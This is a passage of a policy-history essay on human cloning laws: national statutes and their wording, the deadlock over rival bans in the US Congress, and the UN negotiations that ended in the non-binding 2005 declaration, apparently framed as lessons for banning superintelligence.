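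Japan's parliament took this approach even after Dolly. Its criminal ban lists four kinds of embryo by how scientists make them. One is made by nuclear transfer from a body cell, and the other three mix human and animal material. The list omits embryos made by splitting, or by nuclear transfer from the cell of another embryo, although both methods can produce genetic copies. Only ministerial guidelines barred placing those embryos in a womb, and only "for the present". A new way of copying an adult might fall outside the criminal ban until parliament amended it. The advantage of the list is that a researcher can tell from the procedure alone whether it is a crime.

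Australia's ban applies to a result, the cloned embryo, whatever method produced it. Its Act defines a cloned embryo as a "genetic copy of another living or dead human". A prosecutor has to show only that someone copied the genes in the nucleus, not that the copy is identical, so differences in mitochondrial genes are no defense. The Act also expressly covers split embryos. Canada's definition is similar, covering an embryo whose full set of chromosomes comes from a single person, fetus or embryo. Spain had taken the same approach in 1988, when it prohibited cloning by any "procedure capable of originating several identical human beings".

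Proving that an embryo is a copy could still be hard if nobody knows whom it copies. For such cases, Australia had a second offence of creating a human embryo by any process other than fertilisation. It carried a maximum of ten years in prison, and the prosecutor did not have to prove any resemblance.

Britain's 2001 Act relies entirely on this last idea. It names the one permitted way to create an embryo for pregnancy and bans all others. Lord Hunt explained that the bill avoided the word "cloning" because people used it to mean different things in a fast-moving science. According to Hansard, Blears said the ban would reach techniques that people then thought "unachievable or impossible". The ban covers parthenogenesis, for instance, in which an egg develops without sperm.

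A ban this wide can prohibit things nobody objects to. During the debate Blears had to reassure one MP that ICSI, a common fertility treatment, could continue. If scientists found a safe way to help infertile couples that involved neither fertilisation nor cloning, using it would be a crime until Parliament changed the law. The ban also does not cover embryo splitting. The government answered that the licensing authority had refused to license splitting for treatment, so the new Act relied on the old one to prevent it.

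The pre-Dolly laws offer a rough test of these approaches. The Spanish and German clauses described a result and covered nuclear transfer when it arrived, while Britain's clause did neither. Three laws are a small sample, but the wording explains the difference clearly enough. Banning the result also suits cloning unusually well, because a genetic test can prove that someone is a clone.

Finland's Medical Research Act of 1999 still defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation, although Dolly, announced two years earlier, had been cloned without fertilisation. The Act separately prohibited research aimed at cloning a human being, which probably covers any attempt to produce a child. It is doubtful whether the prohibition covers a scientist who clones embryos only for stem cells, which is why Pattinson and Caulfield counted Finland among the countries that might allow research cloning.

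### How quickly the laws came

Mexico had a statute under three months after Dolly was announced in late February 1997. Japan took three years and nine months, Britain four years and nine months, Australia almost six years, and France more than seven. The next table gives the year of each national statute after Dolly, using the dates in *Variations and voids* and adding Japan.

| Year | Countries | Running total |
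|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Mexico, Peru, Denmark | 3 |
| 1998 | Switzerland | 4 |
| 1999 | Israel, Finland | 6 |
| 2000 | Japan | 7 |
| 2001 | United Kingdom | 8 |
| 2002 | Australia, Greece, Netherlands, New Zealand, Russia | 13 |
| 2003 | Belgium, Norway, Italy, South Korea | 17 |
| 2004 | Canada, France | 19 |

The median statute of the nineteen dates from 2002, about five years after the cloning headlines of 1997, and eleven of the nineteen came in 2002 or later. That may be quick for legislation on a difficult subject, but it is slower than a reader of the 1997 headlines might expect.

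The dates make some countries look slower to act than they were, because the survey generally lists the law in force in 2004 rather than the first to address cloning. France banned the creation of embryos for research in 1994, although that law covered nuclear transfer only if read broadly. The New Atlantis dates Denmark's first cloning ban to 1992, which would also place Denmark among the countries that acted before Dolly. British ministers believed until November 2001 that Britain already had a ban.

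Other delays probably arose because the laws covered more than cloning. Canada, France, Italy, Norway and South Korea all put their cloning bans into broad statutes on assisted reproduction, bioethics or biotechnology, where legislators also had to settle much more divisive questions about embryos. In Japan, the government's first bill failed in the spring session of 2000 and returned in November alongside a rival opposition bill. *Human Cloning Legislation in Japan* (Nudeshima, 2001) dates the Act's passage to 30 November. Britain's 2001 bill passed quickly because it left research out. Ministers had promised a ban fifteen months earlier but did not act until an adverse ruling prompted them to, and the bill then passed both houses in a week.

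## Why the United States Congress passed no ban

The day after Dolly made headlines, 88% of American adults told Gallup that human cloning was a bad thing and 6% that it was a good thing, according to law professor Daar's *The Prospect of Human Cloning*. Congress largely agreed, but some members who opposed cloning also opposed a bill to ban it. In February 1998, the Florida Republican Connie Mack told the Senate "We are all against human cloning" while urging senators to block such a bill, according to the Congressional Record's *Human Cloning Prohibition Act* (1998).

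The bill failed, and so did every later one, even though Congress was united against reproductive cloning. The reasons matter to anyone who hopes Congress will ban superintelligence.

### The bills and the votes

Vernon Ehlers, a Michigan Republican, introduced the first bill in early March 1997, within days of the news about Dolly, but it never came to a vote. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, a history by supporters of a full ban, describes the bill as a short text with a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for using a human body cell to produce a clone.

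After Richard Seed announced his plans in January 1998, senators introduced two rival bills. Democrats Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy proposed a partial ban, which would have fined anyone up to $1 million for implanting a cloned embryo and would have lapsed after ten years. Republicans Christopher Bond, Bill Frist and Trent Lott proposed a full ban, which would have made it a crime to create a human embryo by nuclear transfer.

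Lott, the majority leader, brought the Republican bill to the floor about a week later, without a committee hearing. Feinstein led a filibuster, a prolonged debate that takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end. On 11 February, 42 senators voted to end it and 54 voted against. All 42 were Republicans who opposed abortion, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003*. The Democratic bill then died in committee.

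In the winter of 2000 to 2001, two teams of scientists announced plans to clone a human, and Congress tried again to pass a ban. Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican and physician, wrote a full ban, with penalties of up to ten years in prison and a civil fine of at least $1 million. James Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, offered a ten-year partial ban as a substitute. The House rejected Greenwood's version and passed Weldon's on the same day, and did both again in 2003.

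The table lists the main recorded votes on the two kinds of ban. The count for Greenwood's 2001 substitute comes from Voteview's *107th Congress > House > Vote 300* (2001), and the 2007 count from UPI's *US House Defeats Cloning Bill* (2007).

| Date | Chamber | Proposal | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February 1998 | Senate | Full ban (Bond, Frist, Lott) | 42 | 54 | Failed to end the filibuster |
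| 31 July 2001 | House | Partial ban (Greenwood) | 178 | 249 | Failed |
| 31 July 2001 | House | Full ban (Weldon) | 265 | 162 | Passed |
| 27 February 2003 | House | Partial ban (Greenwood) | 174 | 231 | Failed |
| 27 February 2003 | House | Full ban (Weldon) | 241 | 155 | Passed |
| 6 June 2007 | House | Partial ban (DeGette) | 204 | 213 | Failed; needed two-thirds |

The Senate never voted on whether to pass either kind of ban. Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, sponsored the Senate counterpart of Weldon's bill and tried to attach restrictions to unrelated bills. In December 2001 he and other Republicans proposed adding a six-month moratorium on cloning and a plan to drill for oil in Alaska to a bill on railway workers' pensions. The Senate voted 94 to 1 against a motion to end debate and vote on the proposal.

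The Senate came closest to passing a ban in the spring of 2002. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that President George W. Bush endorsed the full ban on 10 April and that forty Nobel laureates opposed it. On 30 April Arlen Specter, Feinstein, Orrin Hatch and Kennedy introduced a partial ban. By June the Senate was about evenly split, with roughly a dozen members undecided, but the party leaders could not agree on which bill to vote on last, so neither got a vote. Days later the Senate blocked Brownback from adding a cloning amendment to a bill on terrorism insurance.

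Members of both parties kept reintroducing these bills for several years. Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, got a House vote on a partial ban in 2007 under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, but the bill didn't win even a simple majority. In 2009 Bart Stupak, a Michigan Democrat, proposed a full ban with sixty Republican co-sponsors and only two Democratic ones. Neither his bill nor a similar Republican one in 2013 reached the floor.

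### A choice among three outcomes

Congress could pass a full ban, pass a partial ban or leave the law as it was. Many people who wanted a full ban preferred no new law to a partial ban, even though a partial ban would at least have prevented the birth of a clone. *NRLC Urges Senators to Oppose S. 2439*, a June 2002 letter from the National Right to Life Committee, the country's leading anti-abortion lobby, called a partial ban "far worse than no legislation at all". Weldon told UPI in 2007 that in this case a partial measure was worse than none.

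Opponents of a partial ban reasoned that it lets scientists create embryos and then makes it a crime to give those embryos a chance to be born. They called such proposals "clone-and-kill" bills. The committee warned that the FBI would have to make sure no cloned embryo survived, and that one clause might require federal agents to seize and destroy embryos themselves.

DeGette answered that her bill would not encourage research cloning, because all cloning was already legal. She seems to have been right about the law. A partial ban would have permitted nothing new, and a laboratory could have frozen its embryos instead of destroying them. But it would also have banned the kind of cloning that most alarmed the public, so supporters of a full ban could reasonably expect that one would be harder to pass afterwards.

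On the other side, most supporters of research cloning preferred no law to a full ban, which would have sent scientists to prison for work they thought might save lives. The two groups therefore ranked the outcomes like this:

| | Opponents of all cloning | Supporters of research cloning |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Full ban | Partial ban |
| Second choice | No law | No law |
| Third choice | Partial ban | Full ban |

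Both groups want to ban reproductive cloning, but each prefers no law to the other group's ban. Suppose each group has 50 of the 100 senators and a bill needs 60 votes. Either ban gets 50 votes and fails. Better negotiation would not help, because each ban is worse than no law for one of the groups. If the opponents of all cloning preferred the partial ban to no law, all 100 senators would vote for it.

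Real legislators were less uniform, which is why the order of the votes mattered so much in June 2002. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 senators support research cloning, 35 hold the National Right to Life position, and 15 want a full ban but would settle for a partial one. If the full ban comes up first, it gets 50 votes and fails. The 15 then back the partial ban, which passes with 65. If the partial ban comes up first, the 15 may hold out for the full ban, in which case both bills fail.

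Tom Daschle, the Democratic majority leader and a supporter of research cloning, wanted to take Brownback's bill first. Brownback refused because he feared that his supporters would vote for the partial ban once his own had failed, according to California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans ‘Appear Dead’ in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon*. Some House members had been willing to accept either ban, since the 2001 totals imply that at least eight voted for Greenwood's partial ban and then, when it lost, for Weldon's full one.

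Even 65 votes would not have been enough to override a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of both chambers. On the morning of the 2007 vote, the White House announced that Bush would veto any bill that allowed research cloning (Fry-Revere, 2007, *The House Votes on Cloning*). Members therefore knew the bill had little chance of becoming law, which makes the vote weaker evidence of what they wanted. Of the 213 votes against the bill, 182 came from Republicans and 31 from Democrats (ProPublica, *House Vote 439*).

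A moratorium was the obvious compromise. In July 2002 the President's Council on Bioethics, which Bush had appointed, unanimously recommended banning reproductive cloning and voted 10 to 7 for a four-year halt to research cloning. Brownback and his Democratic co-sponsor, Mary Landrieu, had tested Senate support for a moratorium a few weeks earlier but failed to break the deadlock. While it lasted, a moratorium on both kinds of cloning would have stopped scientists' work just as a ban would. Some opponents of cloning also disliked the idea, because an expiry date implied that cloning might one day be acceptable.

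A pre-emptive ban was also easy to postpone, because delay seemed to carry little risk while the technology did not exist. In the 1998 debate Kennedy argued that there was no need to act at once because nobody could yet clone a human being. By 2002 fewer people were saying this, but the Washington Examiner's *The Politics of Cloning* describes two dozen or more senators, about half of them Republicans, who wished the issue would go away. Senators could block the other side's bill without risking the birth of a cloned child the following month.

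### The lobbies and their influence

By 2002 about seventy companies, universities, patient groups and scientific societies had joined a coalition to defend research cloning. They argued the research might lead to treatments for diabetes, Parkinson's disease and spinal injuries. The American Society for Cell Biology objected to the prison terms in Weldon's bill and to an import clause that could have denied Americans treatments developed abroad.

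These hopes were speculative. National Journal's *Cloning Begets Diverse Factions* (2002) pointed out that nobody had shown the technique to work, while one patient group was advertising a possible cure for Parkinson's within five years. In January 2006 investigators in Seoul concluded that Hwang Woo Suk's team had fabricated its 2004 report of the first stem cells from a cloned human embryo.

Anti-abortion groups led the opposition, but they had allies on the left. Some feminist and environmental organisations feared that companies would exploit women for their eggs, or that rich parents would use related techniques to select their children's genes. These organisations supported abortion rights and mostly wanted a moratorium. The anti-abortion groups played down their role so that these allies could approach liberal Democrats, and twelve House Democrats who supported abortion rights voted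 for Weldon's bill in 2001.

The Center for Public Integrity, which investigates money in politics, blamed industry lobbying for much of the failure to pass a ban in 1998. It found that the Biotechnology Industry Organization, the main trade group, had spent more than $1.6 million on lobbying in the eighteen months to December 1998, and that the biotech company Genentech had spent over $1 million. These sums cover every issue the two lobbied on, so they are weak evidence of how much was spent on cloning. The anti-abortion side also had money for lobbying. The National Right to Life Committee told National Journal that it had spent $418,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2001, or about $70,000 a month. The trade group had spent roughly $90,000 a month three years earlier.

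The senators' own speeches are better evidence of influence, and they show that patient groups helped persuade some Republicans who might otherwise have voted for a ban. Strom Thurmond, a conservative South Carolina Republican, said replicating a human being was immoral but would not support the 1998 bill. He cited what the Juvenile Diabetes Foundation had told him about stem cells, and mentioned his daughter's diabetes. Mack described the cancers in his family and asked colleagues to hear from patient groups first.

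Twelve Republicans voted against ending the 1998 filibuster, but they did not decide the outcome on their own. If all twelve had switched sides, the motion would still have been six votes short, and no Democrat voted for it. The bill's supporters also made mistakes. Richard Doerflinger, who lobbied for it on behalf of the Catholic bishops, called the early vote "ill-advised", and another critic of cloning thought the text was badly drafted.

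Whether the industry wanted even a partial ban is disputed. The trade group condemned reproductive cloning and praised the Feinstein-Kennedy bill as preferable to the Republican one, but made no effort to pass it once the Republican bill had failed. Doerflinger believed that the Feinstein-Kennedy bill existed only to defeat the Republican one. Feinstein's office replied that it had the votes and that the committee's leaders had refused to act. If Doerflinger was right about the industry, its first choice was no law at all, which is what the deadlock produced. Even scientists who sincerely wanted a partial ban could tolerate having no law, since they could continue their research.

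### What restricts cloning without a federal ban

Congress did restrict public money. Starting in 1996, it added a clause to each year's health budget, known as the Dickey Amendment, that barred using the funds to create or destroy human embryos for research. President Clinton's 1997 order extended the ban on funding human cloning to all federal agencies. Since 2004 Congress has also barred the patent office from granting patents on human organisms, including embryos, although Weldon, who wrote that clause, said it did not cover methods of cloning.

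None of these measures binds a private laboratory. The New Atlantis acknowledged during Bush's presidency that a strongly anti-abortion administration was governing a country with "no limits at all" on privately funded embryo research. The same administration supported a United Nations declaration against all forms of human cloning.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says it can stop reproductive cloning. In letters sent in 1998 and 2001, it said that researchers needed its permission to create a human being by cloning, and that it would refuse because of unresolved safety questions. The 1998 letter went only to the boards that review research at hospitals and universities, so it would not have reached every private clinic.

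The legal basis for the FDA's claim of authority over human cloning is uncertain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* (2006), the agency relied on its powers over drugs and public health, but some legal scholars saw little reason to treat a cloned embryo as a drug. The FDA can also judge only safety and effectiveness, so it might have no grounds for refusing permission if cloning became safe. Donna Shalala, Clinton's health secretary, conceded in April 1998 that the agency's authority did not settle whether cloning should be prohibited.

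The claim had some practical effect. In April 2001 the agency investigated a West Virginia laboratory belonging to Clonaid, a company that intended to clone people, and the laboratory closed soon afterwards. The claim also helped those who wanted to avoid legislation. In January 1998 the biotechnology trade group asked Shalala to assert the agency's authority, and the group's president told the trade reporter Seachrist that this might give the industry "a bit of breathing room" before Congress acted. A month later Feinstein cited the agency's jurisdiction as a reason not to rush.

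State laws are the firmest restriction, but they cover only part of the country. In 2015 The New Atlantis counted seven states with full bans, including Michigan and Virginia, and ten with partial bans, including California and Massachusetts. More than half the states had no law on cloning. Some early laws were temporary. California made its five-year ban permanent in September 2002, a few months before it would have expired, but Louisiana's lapsed in July 2003. Oregon had no cloning law in 2013, when Shoukhrat Mitalipov's laboratory there produced stem cells from cloned human embryos.

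A federal ban might also have faced a challenge in court. Congress could probably have relied on its power to regulate commerce between states, since clinics buy equipment and sell services across state lines. But Daar argued that once cloning was safe, a ban would violate the constitutional right to make one's own decisions about having children. Others doubted that this right covered reproduction without sex, and The New Atlantis noted that the law already forbids incest, partly to protect offspring. Daar's argument is probably weaker now, because it drew on the same privacy rulings as the constitutional right to abortion, which the Supreme Court ended in 2022. Some scholars also claimed that free speech protects research, but this objection is stronger against a full ban than against one that only forbids placing a cloned embryo in a womb.

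## The United Nations negotiations, 2001 to 2005

On 7 August 2001, several researchers told the US National Academy of Sciences that they planned to clone human beings. The same week, RFE/RL reported, France and Germany asked the United Nations to start work on a treaty against reproductive cloning. Three and a half years later, the UN adopted a non-binding text that appeared to condemn research cloning as well as reproductive cloning.

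### A treaty against reproductive cloning only

France and Germany opposed research cloning at home but left it out of their proposal. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*, they thought a full ban could never win broad enough support, while a narrow treaty would be valuable in itself and set a precedent for harder questions. The German delegate, Christian Much, insisted that a narrow scope was the only way to "win the race against some irresponsible researchers", according to a United Nations press release from November 2001. He wanted a binding treaty because he thought nothing weaker would stop research institutions in different countries from competing dishonestly.

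The proposal went to the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee, in which every member state has a seat. On the committee's recommendation, the Assembly adopted a resolution without a vote on 12 December 2001. About fifty states sponsored it. The sponsors listed on the draft, the UN General Assembly's *International convention against the reproductive cloning of human beings* (2001), include Britain and China, which wanted to keep research cloning legal, and Spain, Italy, Honduras and Costa Rica, which soon campaigned against research cloning.

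This unanimity is weak evidence that states agreed on what a treaty should ban, because the resolution did not start negotiations on one. Formal negotiations would begin only once states had agreed on a mandate, a statement of what the treaty should cover (UN News, *Measures on terrorism, human cloning passed by General Assembly*, 2001). The French delegate called the text "purely procedural". A government could sponsor it and still hope to widen the treaty later, and Arsanjani's *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning* (2006) names ten sponsors that later opposed the narrow approach.

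The United Nations planned to settle the mandate in the autumn of 2002 and negotiate the treaty in 2003. A special committee met for a week from 25 February 2002 and spent its first day hearing from five experts on genetics and bioethics. The delegates generally agreed that states should ban reproductive cloning, but they could not agree on whether the treaty should ban only that. They never agreed on a mandate, so treaty negotiations never began.

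### The case for a full ban

By early 2002 the United States opposed the French and German proposal and was lobbying other delegations to do the same. Its allies included Spain, Italy, Costa Rica and the Holy See (the Catholic Church's central government, which can speak at the UN but not vote). By that autumn, about forty countries supported a full ban.

Spain set out the reasoning in a memorandum, which appears with the French and German reply in a working group report, *International convention against the reproductive cloning of human beings* (UN General Assembly, 2002). Spain argued that research cloning exploits human embryos by creating them in order to destroy them, and that a partial ban would be impossible to police. It also expected a partial ban to amount to "tacit acceptance" of whatever it left out, and to strengthen the movement to legalise research cloning.

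The point about policing was overstated, since a law like Britain's can punish implantation without banning the creation of the embryo. Spain argued more convincingly that leaving research cloning out of a treaty would have political effects, and in September 2002 France and Germany revised their proposal in response.

The revised proposal required the treaty to state that a ban on reproductive cloning did not authorise any other kind. It called on states to control other forms of cloning in the meantime through "regulations, moratoria or prohibition". It also committed the Assembly to "favourably consider" any proposal for a second set of negotiations, on other forms of cloning, once the first had finished. The World Health Organization and UNESCO would prepare a paper for the second negotiations by the end of 2003.

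That promise meant little to a government that wanted a full ban, because once a treaty against reproductive cloning existed, Britain and China would have had no reason to accept a second one against research they permitted. Opponents of research cloning had the most leverage while the two subjects remained linked. France and Germany warned that insisting on the link would prevent any treaty, and that researchers were already trying to produce a cloned child. But governments that thought a partial ban would do harm had little reason to adopt one quickly.

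The Holy See made a more general objection in writing in 2004, arguing that human rights depend on a shared understanding of what a human being is, so the world could not "take two different roads" on cloning. Singapore's delegate argued instead that no state or religion should prevail over others with equally deep beliefs, and that delegations should agree to disagree. A treaty that let each country make its own rules on research cloning would therefore have given Singapore what it wanted on the main point in dispute.

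### Rival drafts and a one-vote postponement

In November 2002 the Sixth Committee postponed the decision for a year. During that year Germany, one of the two countries that had written the narrow proposal, stopped supporting it. Early in 2003 the Bundestag, the German parliament, had told the government to change its position, because members of several parties disliked their country promoting a treaty that seemed to tolerate research illegal in Germany.

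Other countries then took the lead on each side. In April 2003 Costa Rica circulated a full draft treaty against all human cloning. That autumn it proposed a resolution that would have started negotiations on such a treaty and encouraged states to prohibit all research on human cloning in the meantime. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* lists 45 sponsors of the resolution, among them the United States, Spain, Italy, Nigeria and the Philippines. Belgium led fourteen states, including Britain, China, Japan and Brazil, in sponsoring a rival resolution for a treaty against reproductive cloning, and France and Germany sponsored neither resolution.

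Belgium's draft differed slightly from the original French and German proposal. It would have obliged states to control other forms of cloning by a ban, a moratorium or legislation, whichever they preferred. A country could have met this obligation by banning research cloning, so the Center for Genetics and Society somewhat overstates the draft's position when it describes it as explicitly affirming the practice. But a country could also have met the obligation by licensing laboratories, as Britain did, so the treaty would have recognised licensed research cloning as an acceptable choice. The French and German text had tried to avoid giving that impression.

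Neither draft came to a vote. On 6 November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference (OIC), a group of more than fifty mostly Muslim states, moved to postpone discussion of the subject for two years. In the debate, as summarised in a United Nations press release, Iran said states needed time to find a consensus and that the OIC was not taking sides. Belgium supported the motion, even though it would shelve Belgium's own draft. Spain opposed it, as did Uganda, an OIC member. The committee approved the motion by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. Nigeria's delegate, who had voted against it, noted that the committee had already deferred the matter for one year and asked whether the next delay would be four years.

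Belgium may have voted to postpone because it expected to lose. The Center for Genetics and Society reports that supporters of the full ban believed they had the votes to start negotiations on their own terms. Britain, China, Japan, France and Germany also voted to postpone, although Germany now told the committee that a treaty would need a mandate covering every aspect of cloning. Many other states were undecided about research cloning.

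If one supporter of the motion had abstained, the vote would have been tied and the motion would have failed. The committee might then have voted to begin work on a treaty against all human cloning. But such a treaty would have bound only the countries that ratified it, and some supporters of research cloning had reportedly said they would boycott the negotiations. Even if the motion had failed, an effective full ban probably would not have followed.

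In December 2003 the full Assembly shortened the delay, deciding without a vote to return to the subject the next year.

### The turn to a declaration

Both camps reintroduced their proposals in the autumn of 2004. More than sixty states sponsored the draft for a full ban, and more than twenty sponsored the draft for a partial one. Spain, under a new socialist government, no longer sponsored the full ban. The Organization of the Islamic Conference (OIC) insisted on consensus, which neither draft could achieve.

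The delegates gave up on a treaty that November and agreed to work on a declaration, based on a text proposed by Italy. A working group met in New York on 14, 15 and 18 February 2005 to finish it but could not agree. Its chairman withdrew a compromise text, which Honduras then reintroduced as its own. The Sixth Committee voted on it that afternoon. The UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 28th meeting* (2005) gives the counts, which appear below with the votes of November 2003 and March 2005.

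| Date | Body | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2003 | Sixth Committee | Postpone the subject for two years | 80 | 79 | 15 |
| 18 February 2005 | Sixth Committee | Vote on the Honduran text first | 69 | 39 | 39 |
| 18 February 2005 | Sixth Committee | Cite UNESCO's condemnation of reproductive cloning | 59 | 47 | 41 |
| 18 February 2005 | Sixth Committee | Delete the paragraph on protecting human life | 48 | 57 | 42 |
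| 18 February 2005 | Sixth Committee | Call for a ban on reproductive cloning by name | 52 | 55 | 42 |
| 18 February 2005 | Sixth Committee | Adopt the declaration | 71 | 35 | 43 |
| 8 March 2005 | General Assembly | Adopt the declaration | 84 | 34 | 37 |

The third, fourth and fifth rows show amendments from Belgium, whose delegate complained that the declaration on human cloning did not clearly condemn reproductive cloning. Honduras and Costa Rica replied that any change would destroy what agreement there was, and asked their supporters to vote against all three. Germany, Mexico and Chile nevertheless helped pass the first amendment, which added a quotation from UNESCO's 1997 declaration to the preamble. That quotation is the only mention of reproductive cloning in the final text, and the United States, Italy and Costa Rica voted against including it.

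The most important amendment failed by three votes. It would have called on states to prohibit reproductive cloning outright, and to prohibit other forms of cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". Germany abstained, although it had helped start the negotiations in order to ban reproductive cloning.

### What the declaration asks of states

The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) has a preamble and six short paragraphs, each calling on member states to act. Paragraph (b) asks them to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human ...".

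In English, "inasmuch as" can mean either "because" or "to the extent that". On the first reading, the paragraph is a call for states to ban all human cloning because all of it violates human dignity. On the second, states need to ban only the forms that violate human dignity or fail to protect human life, and each government can decide which forms those are.

The United States and Russia both voted for the text in committee but read it in these opposite ways. The United States said the declaration called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning without delay. Russia said that under it states would outlaw reproductive cloning while allowing therapeutic cloning to develop within a legal framework. Arsanjani gives the French version as "dans la mesure où" and the Spanish as "en la medida en que", which lean towards Russia's reading but do not settle the matter. The Chinese delegate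 complained that the Chinese version had mistranslated the words altogether.

"Human life" is ambiguous too. Costa Rica's delegate said that Italy's text was essentially the same as an earlier Belgian one, with "a small but clever change" of "being" to "life". An embryo is more easily described as human life than as a human being, so the Italian wording made it harder to argue that research cloning harmed nobody whom the declaration protected. The Council of Europe had been able to agree on its protocol partly because each country could decide for itself who counted as a human being. Some delegations suggested doing the same at the UN, but supporters of a full ban refused.

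The looser reading of paragraph (b) also creates a problem, because if each government may decide which forms of cloning offend human dignity, one could decide that reproductive cloning does not. That decision would be hard to defend, because the UNESCO quotation added by Belgium's amendment names reproductive cloning as an example of a practice contrary to human dignity.

The remaining paragraphs go well beyond cloning:

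- Paragraph (a) asks states to protect human life "adequately" when they apply the life sciences.
- Paragraph (c) asks them to prohibit genetic engineering techniques "that may be contrary to human dignity". It names no technique and gives no test for deciding which ones qualify, so a government could apply it to changing the genes of embryos or to nothing at all.
- Paragraph (d) asks them to prevent the exploitation of women.
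- Paragraph (e) asks them to pass national laws without delay to put the first four paragraphs into effect.
- Paragraph (f) asks them to consider HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria when they fund medical research.

The concern about women arose because research cloning requires human eggs. Nigeria argued that laboratories would obtain them from women in developing countries. Britain argued that the number of eggs needed was limited, because its national stem cell bank could grow and share cells from existing lines and would eventually hold a match for all the main tissue types. Paragraph (d) does not mention eggs, payment or consent, and both supporters and opponents of research cloning could accept it.

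None of this created a legal duty. The declaration has no definitions, penalties, rules on jurisdiction or ways to monitor compliance, all of which France and Germany had said in 2002 that a treaty should contain.

### Why states opposed a ban they agreed with

Every delegation that mentioned reproductive cloning when explaining its February vote against the declaration wanted the practice banned. Britain called it "abhorrent" and urged all states to outlaw it, but opposed the text because others might interpret it as a ban on all human cloning. Britain said each country should reach its own consensus on research. China objected for much the same reason, calling the language vague. Japan had decided in July 2004 to allow scientists to create cloned embryos for research under strict conditions and said the declaration would not change that. Singapore's delegate complained that a worthy aim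 "had been hijacked" to stop promising medical research.

Some of the 34 states that voted against the declaration in the Assembly also opposed research cloning. Canada said all human cloning should be illegal, as it was under Canadian law, but thought the text strayed into reproductive rights, presumably because the phrase "human life" could be used in arguments about abortion. Norway also opposed all cloning and would have joined a consensus, but saw no value in a non-binding declaration that some states had voted against. France voted no although it had passed a law the previous July that prohibited research cloning.

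Some countries that voted in favour were also unenthusiastic. Germany said there was "no cause for celebration" and hoped the text would be a first step out of anarchy. Nigeria supported it for lack of anything better and wanted a binding ban on all cloning within five years.

Turkey, speaking for the OIC, said that a declaration on such a subject would be valuable only if every member state approved it, and that OIC members reserved the right to abstain. Arsanjani, who worked in the UN's legal office, thought this was also a safe strategy because it kept the group on good terms with powerful countries on both sides and strengthened the principle that states should adopt important texts by consensus. Some members wanted to apply that principle to a treaty on nuclear terrorism then under negotiation. Several members also said they wanted to learn more about the medical uses of stem cells before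 deciding.

In the committee roll call, Saudi Arabia, Morocco, Qatar and Bangladesh voted in favour, while Egypt, Indonesia, Iran, Pakistan and Turkey abstained. This contradicts CORDIS's *UN resolution against human cloning lacks political weight, say opponents*, which states that all Islamic nations abstained. Bahrain, Djibouti, Iraq and Kuwait switched from abstaining in committee to voting in favour in the Assembly on 8 March, which accounts for some of the rise from 71 votes to 84.

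### How much weight the declaration carried

Supporters treated the result as a major success. C-Fam, an American group that had campaigned for the full ban, called it a "historic pro-life victory" in *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms*. Costa Rica's ambassador said the declaration had "undeniable moral and political authority" because a majority in the Assembly had backed it. According to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*, President George W. Bush praised the "strong vote" and said he looked forward to working with Congress on a full ban in the United States.

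The majority was smaller than these remarks suggest. The 84 states that voted in favour were 71% of those voting yes or no, but only 44% of the UN's 191 members. Seven more states, including Russia and Nigeria, later told the UN that they had meant to vote in favour, which would bring the total to 91, still less than half of the membership.

The Center for Genetics and Society, which had wanted an effective treaty, concluded that the declaration was "of little consequence". Among the declaration's opponents, Belgium told the committee that the text "lacked any validity" after such a divided vote and that it would not reconsider its own law. The Netherlands had no intention of banning research cloning, Sweden did not feel bound, and Britain said its approach to stem cell research would stay the same. Britain's licensing authority had approved its first research cloning project seven months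 earlier.

The critics have the stronger argument on research cloning. A nonbinding declaration can influence a government only if that government cares about the opinion behind it, and the governments that permitted research cloning had said in advance that they did not. On reproductive cloning, the outcome was worse than neutral. Nearly every government condemned the practice, and a statement limited to condemning it could probably have passed unanimously. The Assembly instead adopted a text that 34 states voted against and that mentions reproductive cloning only in a quotation in the preamble. Finland's delegate regretted that the committee had failed to send the world a strong political message.

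### Whether a narrow treaty was available in 2001

The best evidence that a treaty was achievable is the proposal's list of sponsors in 2001, which included leading members of both camps that later formed. UNESCO's members had already condemned reproductive cloning in a 1997 declaration, which the General Assembly endorsed a year later. The Council of Europe had agreed on a binding protocol in only eight months. If the Assembly had gone straight to drafting while the proposal still had broad support, it might have had a treaty ready to sign by 2003.

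The evidence on the other side is stronger. The 2001 sponsors had agreed to hold meetings, and opposition appeared as soon as those meetings turned to the treaty's scope. American resistance was predictable because the House of Representatives had passed a full ban in July 2001 after rejecting a partial one, although France and Germany hoped the United States would state its objections without trying to block the treaty. The Council of Europe's speed is also a poor guide, since it was adding to a convention that already prohibited creating embryos for research. Anything the UN treaty left out would have stayed legal unless national governments prohibited it.

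France and Germany could still have pushed for a vote. The Assembly can adopt a treaty without consensus, and countries that dislike it need not join. In 2002, when about forty states openly supported a full ban, a vote might have given France and Germany a mandate for a treaty banning only reproductive cloning. Waiting for consensus gave the full-ban states time to organise. By the autumn of 2003 it was probably too late, since a majority of states then seemed to favour a full ban.

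How much was lost by pursuing the wider aim depends on which countries would have joined a narrow treaty. A narrow treaty would have changed little for Britain or Japan, which already had criminal bans. It would have mattered more in countries without a law, where a doctor barred from cloning at home might have gone to work. The most obvious country without a national ban was the United States, but joining a UN treaty would have required the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which could not pass a ban of its own.

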